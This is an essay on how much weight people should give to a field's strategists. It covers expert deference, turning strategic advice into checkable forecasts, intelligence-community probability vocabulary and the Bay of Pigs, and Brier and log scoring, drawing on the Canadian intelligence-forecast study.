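# How far a research field should defer to its own strategists

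## What it means to defer to a strategist, and why strategists are hard to check

Deferring to someone means believing or doing something because they believe or advise it, without working through the reasons oneself. Patients defer to doctors, and car owners defer to mechanics. Researchers also defer, often within their own field. A chemist trusts a published boiling point, and a doctoral student picks a problem because a senior colleague thinks it is important.

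The senior colleague is acting as a strategist, someone whose views on what a field should work on, and why, guide other people's choices. Strategic advice is a recommendation about a field's direction, together with the predictions and values behind it. When results come quickly, people can usually recognize bad advice and stop following it. But in fields whose outcomes are decades away, such as flood defence, nuclear waste and the risks of advanced AI, a strategist can guide a generation of colleagues before anyone learns whether the advice was sound. A funder or student in such a field still has to decide how much weight to give the advice, meaning how large a share of the influence it should have over a belief or a budget.

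### What people defer about

*Tools for deferring gracefully* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) points out that people adopt each other's judgements of value as well as of fact. The difference matters for strategy. An engineer who accepts a hydrologist's forecast of sea-level rise defers on a fact, which can eventually be checked by measuring the sea. If she also ranks building new barriers above moving people inland because a respected colleague does, she defers on a priority. That ranking depends partly on facts, but also on a view about what matters more, which measurement can't settle.

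She might instead defer only on which questions deserve her time. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *Dangers of deference* (2022) recommends that researchers who want to explore respond to a trusted person's surprising view by investigating what that person investigated and judging the answer for themselves. This seems to be the mildest form of deference, since it leaves beliefs alone, but it still determines what she works on for years. If everyone in a field takes their questions from the same person, the field may also leave good questions unasked.

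(Employees also carry out plans they don't believe in, because somebody has to decide and the group needs to move together. That is coordination. It causes trouble here only when people start to mistake the boss's working assumptions for their own conclusions.)

### Why some deference is unavoidable

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) makes the standard philosophical case for deference. Suppose A has done the work and has evidence for some claim. B has not done the work, may lack the training to do it, and might not be able to follow A's evidence, but has good reasons to think that A did the work properly. Hardwig argues that B's belief in the claim is then rational, even though B has no evidence for the claim itself. If it were not, most of what anyone believes in a complex society would be irrational, and the more a society learned, the less rational its members would become. Someone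 who insisted on checking everything personally would have cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred.

Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups in different places then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many contributors to such a paper could not say how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it.

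Hardwig grants that a talented enough person might avoid relying on any given expert, though not on all of them at once. Two writers on AI risk have disagreed about how practical this is. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Benson-Tilsen describes going into decision theory, the formal study of choice, mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential early writer on AI risk, was working on it. Wei Dai objected in the comments that people planning to spend a career on AI risk could have become experts on its strategic questions first. Benson-Tilsen replied that any one of those questions would take at least a career. Both can be partly right, because a newcomer has to defer on most of the strategy but can choose which part to stop deferring on.

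Hardwig's argument also has conditions that strategy does not clearly meet. He restricts it to claims for which there is evidence, which excludes the value judgements involved in setting a priority. He expects experts to be right more often than laypeople where sustained inquiry is an effective way of finding the answer, as it plainly is for the mass of a particle. It is much less clear whether thirty years of thinking about a field's direction makes someone better at choosing it, and that is most of what a person needs to find out when deciding how much weight to give a strategist's view. Hardwig also says that where nobody can tell who the experts are, "rational deference becomes impossible."

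### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up the practical side. In what he called the novice/2-expert problem, two people who both claim expertise disagree, and a listener with no usable opinions on the subject has to decide which of them to trust. By an expert Goldman means someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to answer new questions in it. (A reputation for expertise is something else, and people can have one without the other.) The listener's handicap is that much of what an expert offers in argument is "esoteric", Goldman's word for statements whose truth the listener cannot check. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help anyway:

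- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other;
- agreement from additional experts;
- appraisals by people who judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials;
- evidence of interests and biases;
- past track records.

Goldman thought track records might be the best of these, and gave the example of an eclipse. In 2000, only specialists could assess the claim that an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check it. If someone keeps making such predictions and keeps being right, a novice who knows no astronomy can infer that the person has some special way of knowing. The novice can then extend that trust to people the proven expert has trained or vouches for.

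Long-range strategy weakens this kind of evidence more than any other. The eclipse test requires waiting for the predicted date to arrive, and doing so repeatedly. Without a few proven strategists to start from, trust can't spread outward to others either.

Strategists mostly become known by writing and debating, so there are plenty of arguments to examine. Goldman suggests that a novice who can't judge the content may still notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't, though he admits that a polished debater can fake this. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is harsher and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who lack the same skill. In a subject where events rarely test the claims, a fluent strategist can keep winning debates for a long time. Agreement from others is useful only to the extent that they would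 have noticed a mistake, and in a small field many of them may have learned the subject from the same few writers. Credentials mostly certify training and research ability, which may be different from judgement about direction.

Evidence about interests is the most usable, because a novice can find out who pays an adviser without waiting thirty years. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But such evidence is little help in choosing between rivals who both have something to gain, and Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating its results to outsiders to win funds.

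Levy reviews Goldman's list and concludes that each kind of evidence takes expertise to apply in the disputes where people need it most. For instance, to know whether experts agree too readily, you have to know how much scientists in that specialty ought to rely on each other. Levy thinks people use these criteria to extend trust they already have to new sources, and cannot use them to check whether their original trust was well placed.

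This seems right about a stranger facing a bitter public dispute, which is Levy's main case. The person deciding how far to follow a field's strategist is often better placed. Goldman sets aside novices who could train up in time, and he distinguishes the novice's problem from that of scientists assessing each other, who can test a colleague's claims against what they already know. A working member of a field is somewhere between the novice and the fellow scientist, because she can't judge the thirty-year plan but can judge some of what the strategist says along the way.

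### Forecasts, explanations and advice

Strategists produce several kinds of statement, and it is easy to credit them for one on the strength of another. A forecast is a statement that something will happen. An explanation gives an account of why things happen as they do. Advice tells people what to do, and it needs more ingredients than a forecast. Doing A is better than doing B, on the usual account of rational choice, when

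Σ p(o | A) · v(o) > Σ p(o | B) · v(o)

where p(o | A) is the probability of outcome o if the field does A, v(o) is how good that outcome would be, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. An ordinary forecast supplies only p(o), the chance of the outcome given whatever people end up doing. An adviser also has to know how the chances shift with the choice and how much each result matters. And the comparison covers only options that somebody thought of.

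Suppose a wheat fungus is spreading through neighbouring countries. Ines extends the trend line and gives an 80% chance that it will arrive within ten years. Pavel, who understands how the spores travel on the wind, overrates the mountains in their path and gives 20%. The fungus arrives, so Ines made the better forecast. But she had advised spending the research budget on border inspections, which do nothing about wind. Pavel had advised breeding resistant wheat, because it was cheap and would also help against a related fungus already in the fields. A funder who ranked the two by their forecasts would have followed the wrong one. (Good explainers can give bad advice as well. Pavel might have bred a variety that farmers refused to plant.)

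Wei Dai made a similar distinction in the exchange under *The problem of graceful deference*. He thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic background, but that people had mistakenly deferred to him on the choice of high-level directions. Benson-Tilsen answered that being good at the background is strong evidence of being good at strategy. The strength of that evidence is an empirical question, and it could vary a lot between people.

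### Two obstacles

A weather forecaster who states a chance of rain every morning learns by evening whether it rained, and has about 11,000 results after thirty years, whereas someone who has advised a field for thirty years on a thirty-year problem may have one result.

This affects how good the adviser becomes, as well as how well others can check them. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied skilled professionals at work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that whether expert intuition deserves trust depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person had a chance to learn its regularities. A weather forecaster gets that chance daily, while a strategist who is just as clever may never get it.

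One obstacle to checking strategists is that outcomes are known only after the decision. Roussos (2020) gives an imaginary example in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*. Ade, a policymaker, must plan flood defences on the Thames for the next fifty years, and needs to know whether the river will rise by more than 50 centimetres. He asks ten experts, and their answers range from unlikely to very likely. Ade must decide decades before anyone can tell which of them were right.

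The other obstacle would remain even if Ade could wait. If he builds the barriers and London stays dry, he can't tell whether the advice was good without knowing what the river would have done to an unprotected city and what the money would have achieved elsewhere. These outcomes are counterfactual, meaning they would have happened had somebody chosen differently, so no one ever observes them. When a strategist warns of a disaster and persuades people to prevent it, the record looks much like that of a false alarm. A weather forecaster doesn't have this problem, because the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains.

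Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work well, you know the mechanic can fit brake pads, but you learn little about whether the old ones needed replacing. On a larger scale, researchers still dispute how the 2008 recession affected death rates. Some attribute more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to it, while others find that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. They disagree even though the recession actually happened and mortality is among the easier things to measure, so we should not expect a quick verdict on a research strategy that nobody tried.

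### Independent impressions

An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own evidence, before adjusting for what others think. It can draw on other people's arguments, to the extent the person has weighed them, but not on the mere fact that others hold a view. Their all-things-considered view is what they believe after that adjustment. *Independent impression* (2022), an entry in the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, traces the term to a 2008 blog discussion in which Yudkowsky suggested it. The economist Robin Hanson later complained that the line is blurry, since it's unclear whether something I looked up in an encyclopedia is my own impression or a belief I borrowed. He has a point, but a rough line is enough for most purposes.

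Suppose a researcher's own evidence suggests a 30% chance that some method will work. Two strategists she respects say 70%, so she moves to 55%. She should use 55% when deciding what to work on. But if she reports only that number, a colleague who has also read the two strategists will count their views twice. Benson-Tilsen therefore advises people to state both the unadjusted and adjusted probabilities, and to say when they are deferring and to whom. Strategists should do this too, since they also borrow much of what they believe, and the part worth testing is what they add themselves.

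Anyone deciding how much weight to give a strategist's advice can first turn it into claims definite enough to check, then score the ones whose outcomes are known. For claims that are still open, or that depend on a path the field never took, they can look for substitutes for the missing outcomes. The next step is to discount whatever part of the strategist's standing comes from fame or from people repeating one another. It makes sense to choose a weight and act on it only after these steps.

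## Turning strategic writing into claims that can be checked

Strategic advice usually arrives as an essay or a talk, and few authors write those with a grader in mind. So the assessor has to do some rewriting first. Suppose a respected malaria researcher, Okello, writes the following (the case is imaginary):

"We should move half the field's effort from improving today's malaria drugs to finding a new type of drug, because resistance will make today's drugs ineffective across Africa within ten years."

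That sentence rests on at least five claims, though people will tend to accept or reject it whole. Okello stated only one of them, the forecast about resistance. The advice also depends on the others, which a reader can find by supposing each one false and asking whether the advice still holds. For instance, if a new type of drug took only three years to develop, the field could wait and see whether resistance spread, so Okello must believe that development is slow.

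| Claim | Scorable question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance will defeat today's drugs across Africa | By the end of 2036, will at least ten African countries have found the standard drug failing in more than 10% of patients? | The World Health Organization's malaria report for 2036 |
| New types of drug take a long time | Did the five newest types take a median of ten years or more from first human trial to approval? | Trial registries and regulators' approval records |
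| The field neglects new types | In 2025, did less than 20% of the three largest funders' malaria drug money go to them? | The funders' grant databases |
| Moving half the effort would bring a new drug sooner | None: a causal claim, and nobody will see both paths | |
| Helping later patients justifies slower progress for present ones | None: a value judgement | |

Only the top row requires a long wait to check. The second and third rows concern the past and present, so an assessor can look up the answers this week.

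Each question has a date, a threshold and a named source, because people can argue indefinitely about a claim that lacks any of these. Okello wrote "across Africa", which might mean ten countries or forty, and "defeat", which might mean failure in a tenth of patients or in most of them. Whoever writes the question has to choose a meaning, and that choice can make Okello look better or worse. Where the text doesn't settle the meaning, it's safer to write a strict and a lenient version of the question and see whether the verdict changes. It also helps to name a second source in case the first stops publishing.

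Political questions can take this form too. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) drew on a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament's questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date and whether China's growth would exceed a given rate in a given quarter. The agency chose questions relevant to foreign policy and required wording precise enough for judges to record an outcome.

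The causal claim can be partly tested by asking whether a new type of drug will enter a large trial by 2034 if funders move half their money by 2029. The question is dropped if they don't move the money, and if they do, the answer shows what happened after the move. The value judgement stays in the table but is flagged, because a funder who disagrees with Okello about it should reject the advice even if every forecast comes true.

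(US intelligence agencies, whose methods fill much of what follows, avoid the last two rows. As *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the agencies' joint website, puts it, they make no policy recommendations.)

The top row still lacks a probability. Okello wrote that resistance "will" defeat the drugs, and a person might write that with 95% confidence or with 60%.

### Sherman Kent and the poets

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent (1964) described how he discovered this problem as a senior CIA analyst. In March 1951 his board, which oversaw US intelligence estimates, warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility." A few days later the State Department's head of policy planning asked what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the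 phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

The Soviet bloc did not attack Yugoslavia in 1951. The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and lower is better. A 20% forecast of an attack therefore scores 0.04, and an 80% forecast scores 0.64. The same sentence could be a good or bad forecast, depending on which board member's interpretation is scored.

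Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, then decided that the distinctions were sharper than their evidence could support. On the second attempt they began with the numbers and kept five levels:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6;
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12;
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10;
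- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10;
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5.

They reserved "possible", with no adjective, for things that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate. The same rule is useful for reading strategists. Someone who writes only that a disaster is possible has made no forecast, and shouldn't get credit for one if the disaster comes.

A few colleagues pinned the chart to their walls, and many others laughed at it. Kent's most articulate opponents, whom he called the "poets", thought he was forcing a false precision on language that could convey only a general sense. He conceded that they had one strong argument, which was that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning however carefully a writer chose the word. He also could not enforce the rules, because nobody would tell the director of the CIA that a phrase he had just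 written in by hand was not allowed. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, and the editors who later republished his essay noted that his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail." *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an early draft of the 2018 study, cites a review of 379 declassified US estimates from 1964 to 1994, in which 4% of the key judgements used numbers.

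Kent suspected that vagueness also appealed to writers. An analyst facing a hard estimate looks for a word such as "apparently", "suggests" or "reportedly", which sounds like a commitment to a claim but leaves someone else, or nobody, responsible for it.

Some ordinary phrases carry a fairly stable meaning, which helps anyone trying to score old essays. For *Def of Estimative Expressions*, the CIA asked analysts and policy staff to put odds on common expressions. Both groups most often read "better than even chance" as 60%, and 78% of analysts and 87% of policy staff gave answers within ten points of that. The analysts' most common answer for "serious possibility" was also 60%, but only 49% of them came within ten points of it. Agreement on "believe", a word strategists use constantly, was only slightly higher, at 55%.

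### The "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

President Kennedy is probably the best-known reader to have been misled by a vague phrase. In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, evaluated a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. They wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success." According to Friedman and colleagues, they had privately agreed on about 30%. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said that his team had expected readers to take "a fair chance" as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

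Gray should have written 30%, as the usual lesson has it, but the memorandum shows that the number alone would have been ambiguous. The Chiefs judged initial military success likely, but wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a guide to the published documents, treats the "fair chance" as conditional on significant local support within two days. Readers would have needed to know whether the 30% already allowed for the chance that no support would come. If it assumed an uprising, and an uprising had only a 50% chance of happening, the overall chance of success was closer to 15%.

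The Chiefs had evaluated a landing near the city of Trinidad, from which the exiles could retreat into the mountains and join guerrillas. Bates and Rosenbloom (1998), in *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, recount that Kennedy found this too conspicuous and asked for a quieter site. The CIA chose the Bay of Pigs, which was surrounded by swamps and eighty miles from the mountains. The landing there failed, but the Chiefs had given a "fair chance" to the Trinidad landing, which never took place. Anyone scoring their forecast should therefore mark it void rather than count it as a miss (or, on Gray's reading, as a hit).

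Bates and Rosenbloom also describe a case in which numbers didn't help. Officers who inspected the exiles' training camp put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15, and reported that the operation would fail without surprise. The Chiefs' next report still predicted initial success. Earlier, Gray's own committee had been gloomier than the report that went out under the Chiefs' names. Some of the doubt was lost in the wording, and some as the advice passed up the chain. An assessor should likewise read a strategist's original text, because admirers and critics both tend to play down its conditions when they summarize it.

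### The current American standard

US intelligence now has something close to what Kent wanted. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, issues a rulebook called Directive 203. It dates from 2007, and the director approved revisions in January 2015 and June 2023. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as amended, an analyst who expresses likelihood in words must use one of these terms:

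| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must also keep likelihood separate from confidence, which here means how good the basis for a judgement is. They are not allowed to state both in the same sentence. A person can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Okello might give resistance a 70% chance based on only one small survey, and a funder would want to know both the estimate and what it was based on.

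Other rules in the directive would suit strategists too. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when an argument depends on it, explain what follows if it is false, and name signs that would change their minds. They should say clearly what they expect to happen, when, and how likely it is, so that others can assess their accuracy later. They shouldn't avoid a difficult judgement because they might be wrong.

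Defining the terms doesn't guarantee that readers absorb the definitions. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021) revisits an experiment by Wintle and colleagues, who found that the American scheme did not produce the shared understanding desirable in national security. Many writers also seem to ignore the scheme. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used it. The analyst thinks seven bands are too many to be usable and proposes four. An assessor therefore can't assume that "likely" in a strategist's essay means 55–80% unless the strategist has adopted the scale.

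### What the words cost

Friedman and colleagues tested the poets' claim that finer probabilities are bogus. They used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a verbal band and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. With three equal bands, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. If the extra detail was noise, rounding should not have worsened the scores, and it might even have improved them by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

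They tried the directive's seven bands, seven equal bands, three bands (low, moderate and high confidence) and two. Two bands correspond to phrases like "we judge", which convey only that something is more likely than not. The average increase in error was:

| Forecasters | Directive's bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
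| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their losses look enormous partly because they had so little error to begin with. If one of them gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to the middle of the lowest of seven equal bands raises it to about 7% and the score to 0.0051, which is still small but roughly thirteen times worse. Most of the lost accuracy came from the two ends of the scale, and the directive's narrow end bands avoid much of it. Accuracy at the ends matters to fields that study rare disasters, where a 1% risk and a 10% risk can justify quite different budgets.

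For ordinary forecasters, though, the loss from using the directive's bands was statistically significant but small, at less than 1%. The large losses came from the coarse phrases, which people use most. A strategist who writes "I think this will happen" discards a good deal of what they know, and could keep most of it by choosing from seven defined terms instead.

The study may understate the harm in practice. Its forecasters gave numbers, not words, and the rounding assumes that readers take every phrase at its midpoint. Kent's board members did not do this even with their own phrase. The study may also overstate the harm for long-range forecasts. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and although the result held for the shorter and longer forecasts in the data, none of those ran to many years. Over ten years, the difference between 60% and 65% may well mean nothing.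 That is still no reason to withhold the number, because readers can round 65% to "likely" themselves, but they can't recover the number if they are given only the word.

Not being a numbers person isn't much of an excuse for avoiding numerical probabilities. Friedman and colleagues found that forecasters with more skill, more practice or an hour's training in probability could usually make finer useful distinctions between probabilities. Numeracy and education added little once the researchers controlled for skill. The average superforecaster could use about eleven levels of probability, the number Kent and Foster had abandoned as too many.

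### Assembling the record

A strategist who has written for twenty years may have made several hundred claims, and the choice of which ones to score can determine the result in advance. If 60 of 100 claims came true, an admirer could publish twenty hits and a critic could publish twenty misses. Both lists would be accurate, but readers of either one wouldn't learn that the success rate was 60%. Even someone who answered 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin could expect about fifty hits, enough for an impressive list. A selective list can't supply a success rate, but it can still be useful if its author is open about how they chose the entries, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel was when he called his own list of Eliezer Yudkowsky's past predictions selective.

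The remedy is to write down the search rule before reading anything. For Okello it might be every essay and recorded talk from 2010 to 2020, and every statement in them about something that had not yet happened. If that is too much to read, the assessor can number the essays, draw fifty at random and take every claim from those. Claims that Okello later deleted count if an archive has them. A forecast that appears in six essays counts once, or a favourite theme will swamp the rest. (Friedman and colleagues had a similar problem, and treated their data as 380 questions instead of 888,328 independent forecasts.)

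Someone then has to turn the prose into probabilities. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, point out that research on accuracy has in effect been limited to forecasts with clear events and numerical odds, which excludes most of what people write. They propose inferring the probabilities from the text. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, did this with 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports to compare the reports with a prediction market. Experienced analysts who had not taken part in the market read the reports and supplied the probabilities.

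The coders should not know who wrote the passages, since someone who admires Okello will read "may well" as a higher probability if the event happened. Coders from a small field may recognize the style anyway, so it's better to recruit people from outside the field and ask them afterwards to guess the author. One coder isn't enough. In *Better Together* (2019), fifteen raters used criteria from Directive 203 to grade the reasoning in 64 reports. Individual ratings were unreliable, but pooled ratings agreed well, and the study recommends groups of at least three. The coders here would be judging what probability a passage expresses rather than grading its reasoning, but Kent's experience suggests that this is no easier.

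Averaging coders' readings can hide disagreement between them. If three coders read a phrase as 20%, 50% and 80%, the mean is 50%, a cautious forecast that the author may never have made. The assessor should record all the readings, score the claim at the lowest and the highest, and publish a separate list of claims whose verdict changes between the two. A Canadian study that Mandel describes in Policy Options scored just over 1,500 intelligence forecasts whose outcomes coders could settle unambiguously. Anyone using such a figure also needs to know how many forecasts were left out.

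Each claim also needs a date, the author's age at the time, and a note of what the author could have known then. A prediction Okello made as a nineteen-year-old student is weak evidence about Okello's judgment at fifty. It should stay in the record with those details so that readers can discount it themselves. Any discount for youth has to apply to early correct predictions as well as early wrong ones.

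Hindsight is the hardest thing to keep out when judging whether a vague claim was right. If Okello once wrote that the standard drugs were "living on borrowed time", readers will remember it as a prediction if resistance spreads and as a figure of speech if it doesn't. In 2011 the CIA told President Obama there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and colleagues recount that when Obama pressed for detail, one senior official said 60% and another said 95%. Bin Laden was there, so the phrase now looks right for both officials, although their Brier scores would be 0.16 and 0.0025 (lower is better).

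As a safeguard, coders can write each question and its probability before any of them looks up what happened, and someone else can check the outcomes. Asking the author what they meant is less reliable, since Gray explained "a fair chance" long after the invasion had failed. Notes from the time are much better. Analysts in the Canadian division that Mandel studied recorded a number for each verbal forecast as they wrote it, even though the finished reports left the numbers out, and strategists could do the same.

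## Scoring forecasts and judging how much a score shows

A forecast is resolved when its outcome is known well enough to score. The simplest grade for a set of resolved forecasts is the share that came true, but this counts a 55% forecast the same as a 99% forecast, ignoring how sure the adviser was.

Another natural rule penalizes a forecast by the distance between its probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, but this rewards exaggerated confidence. An adviser who gave 70% to an event that happened would lose 0.3. If Okello, the imaginary malaria researcher, believes an event has a 70% chance and writes 70%, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Writing 100% cuts the expected loss to 0.3, so Okello does best by claiming to be certain.

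### Rules that reward honesty

A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading probabilities under which forecasters expect the best score by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is one. It squares the distance instead of taking it as it is, and Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives a short proof that this is enough. Someone who believes the chance is p and states q expects a score of

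p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The stated number q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Stating any number other than the honest p therefore makes the expected score worse.

Honesty matters here even though nobody writing an essay in 2012 was trying to minimise a Brier score, because the proof also works if p is the true chance of the event instead of the author's belief. It then shows that when two people face the same questions, the one whose probabilities are closer to the true chances (by mean squared error) has the better expected score. The distance rule doesn't have this property and would favour whoever exaggerated.

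The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so the penalty is 0.36 if an event given 70% occurs and 2.30 if an event given 10% occurs. The log and Brier scores differ most over extreme forecasts. When an event fails to happen, the Brier penalty is 0.98 for a forecast of 99% and 1 for a forecast of 100%, while the log penalties are 4.6 and infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares the infinite penalty to the ruin of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game.

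The log score is also more sensitive to errors about rare events. Putting a 1% risk at 5% adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier penalty, the same as putting an even chance at 54%, but the expected log penalty is nearly eight times as large for the first mistake. This is an advantage in a field that studies rare disasters. The log score is risky for old essays, though, because people other than the forecasters supplied the probabilities. If a coder reads "will certainly" as 100% and the event doesn't happen, that one phrase makes the penalty for the whole record infinite. A reasonable compromise is to use the Brier score for the main result, then check whether the log score supports it when every forecast is limited to between 1% and 99%.

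(When a question has three or more possible answers, the Brier score has a quirk. MacKay imagines a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster had given win, draw and loss 50%, 30% and 20%, and another had given them 55%, 45% and nothing. The first gets the better Brier score, despite having given the actual result a lower probability. The log score ignores how people divided the rest, and so does the Brier score when a question has only two answers.)

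Even a proper rule stops encouraging honesty if the reward isn't proportional to the score. MacKay's mathematics department at York ran prediction tournaments for football's World Cup. He explains that a prize for first place would give people in second or third a reason to exaggerate near the end, since only a lucky streak could put them ahead. When MacKay was leading in 2010 with a few games left, he switched to more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead. Public reputation can work like a prize for first place, so a strategist's published probabilities may be more extreme than their private ones.

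### Splitting the score

A single Brier score mixes together the difficulty of the questions and two different skills. To separate them, put all the forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Let o be the share of all the events that happened, and for each group k let f_k be the stated probability, o_k the share of that group's events that happened, and w_k the group's share of the forecasts. Then

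Brier = o(1 − o) − Σ w_k (o_k − o)² + Σ w_k (f_k − o_k)²

The first term is the variance of the outcomes, which the adviser can't control and which is largest when half the events happen. The second term, discrimination, measures how far the adviser's probabilities separated events that happened from events that didn't. More discrimination is better because it lowers the score. The third term, calibration error, is the gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

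The formula follows from applying the earlier proof to each group, which shows that the average score in group k is o_k(1 − o_k) + (f_k − o_k)². Averaging the first term over all the groups gives the outcome variance minus discrimination.

In a small example, three advisers each forecast the same ten events, seven of which happen. Adviser A gives every event a 90% chance, and B gives every event 70%. C gives 90% to seven events, six of which happen, and 10% to the other three, one of which happens.

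| Adviser | Outcome variance | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.210 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.250 |
| B | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| C | 0.210 | 0.058 | 0.018 | 0.170 |

B scores better than A only because it is better calibrated. Neither discriminates between the events, because each gave every event the same probability, so neither would help a funder choose among the ten projects behind them. C would be more useful to that funder, although it is less well calibrated than B. The log score ranks the three the same way, at 0.76 for A, 0.61 for B and 0.54 for C.

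Anyone who knew that about 70% of such projects succeed could have matched B's perfect calibration without knowing anything about these ten. So when people praise a strategist as well calibrated, it's worth asking whether the strategist could also tell which projects were more likely to succeed.

Ten questions are too few to be sure that C can. Suppose C had no idea which events would happen and picked seven of them at random for the 90% forecasts. The chance of including at least six of the seven that happened would be 22 in 120, or 18%. Small groups tend to flatter an adviser's discrimination, because some of them will contain mostly successes or mostly failures by luck. (If every forecast had its own group, discrimination would be perfect for anyone.)

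### The Canadian intelligence forecasts

The Canadian study mentioned earlier, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), uses a much longer record. It examines internal reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the unit that gives the Canadian government strategic assessments.

The reports contained 3,881 judgements. About a quarter were explanations of past or current events, and another 15% were conditional forecasts of the kind "if X happens, Y is likely". That left 2,315 unconditional forecasts. The analysts put numbers on 1,943 of these, using a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10, and left the rest unnumbered because the wording ("could", "might") was too vague. Two experts from outside the division then looked up what happened and gave a clear yes or no in 1,562 cases. They agreed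 on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both of them coded. After dropping 48 more forecasts for other reasons, such as having several authors, Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 to score.

The mean Brier score was 0.074. Someone who knew the overall frequency and forecast it every time, as B did, would have scored 0.240, the variance of the outcomes. Discrimination lowered the score from that level by 0.182, and calibration error raised it by 0.016. The forecasts therefore explained 76% of the outcome variance (0.182/0.240). The analyst was on the right side of even odds in 94% of cases.

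This is a very good result, but it could depend on which forecasts were excluded. When Mandel and Barnes restored the ambiguous outcomes and gave them partial credit, the score rose to 0.090. Treating the unnumbered forecasts as 50% raised it to 0.097. The forecasts still showed substantial skill with either change.

Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones between events that happened and events that didn't. The study measures this by roughly the chance that an event that happened had received a higher probability than one that didn't, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Senior analysts, who usually had more than four years in the job, scored 0.951, and junior analysts scored 0.909. The difference is statistically significant but not large.

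Calibration was good too, and the main error was underconfidence. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than their stated probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect the cause is a professional norm of caution, since analysts have to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and clients.

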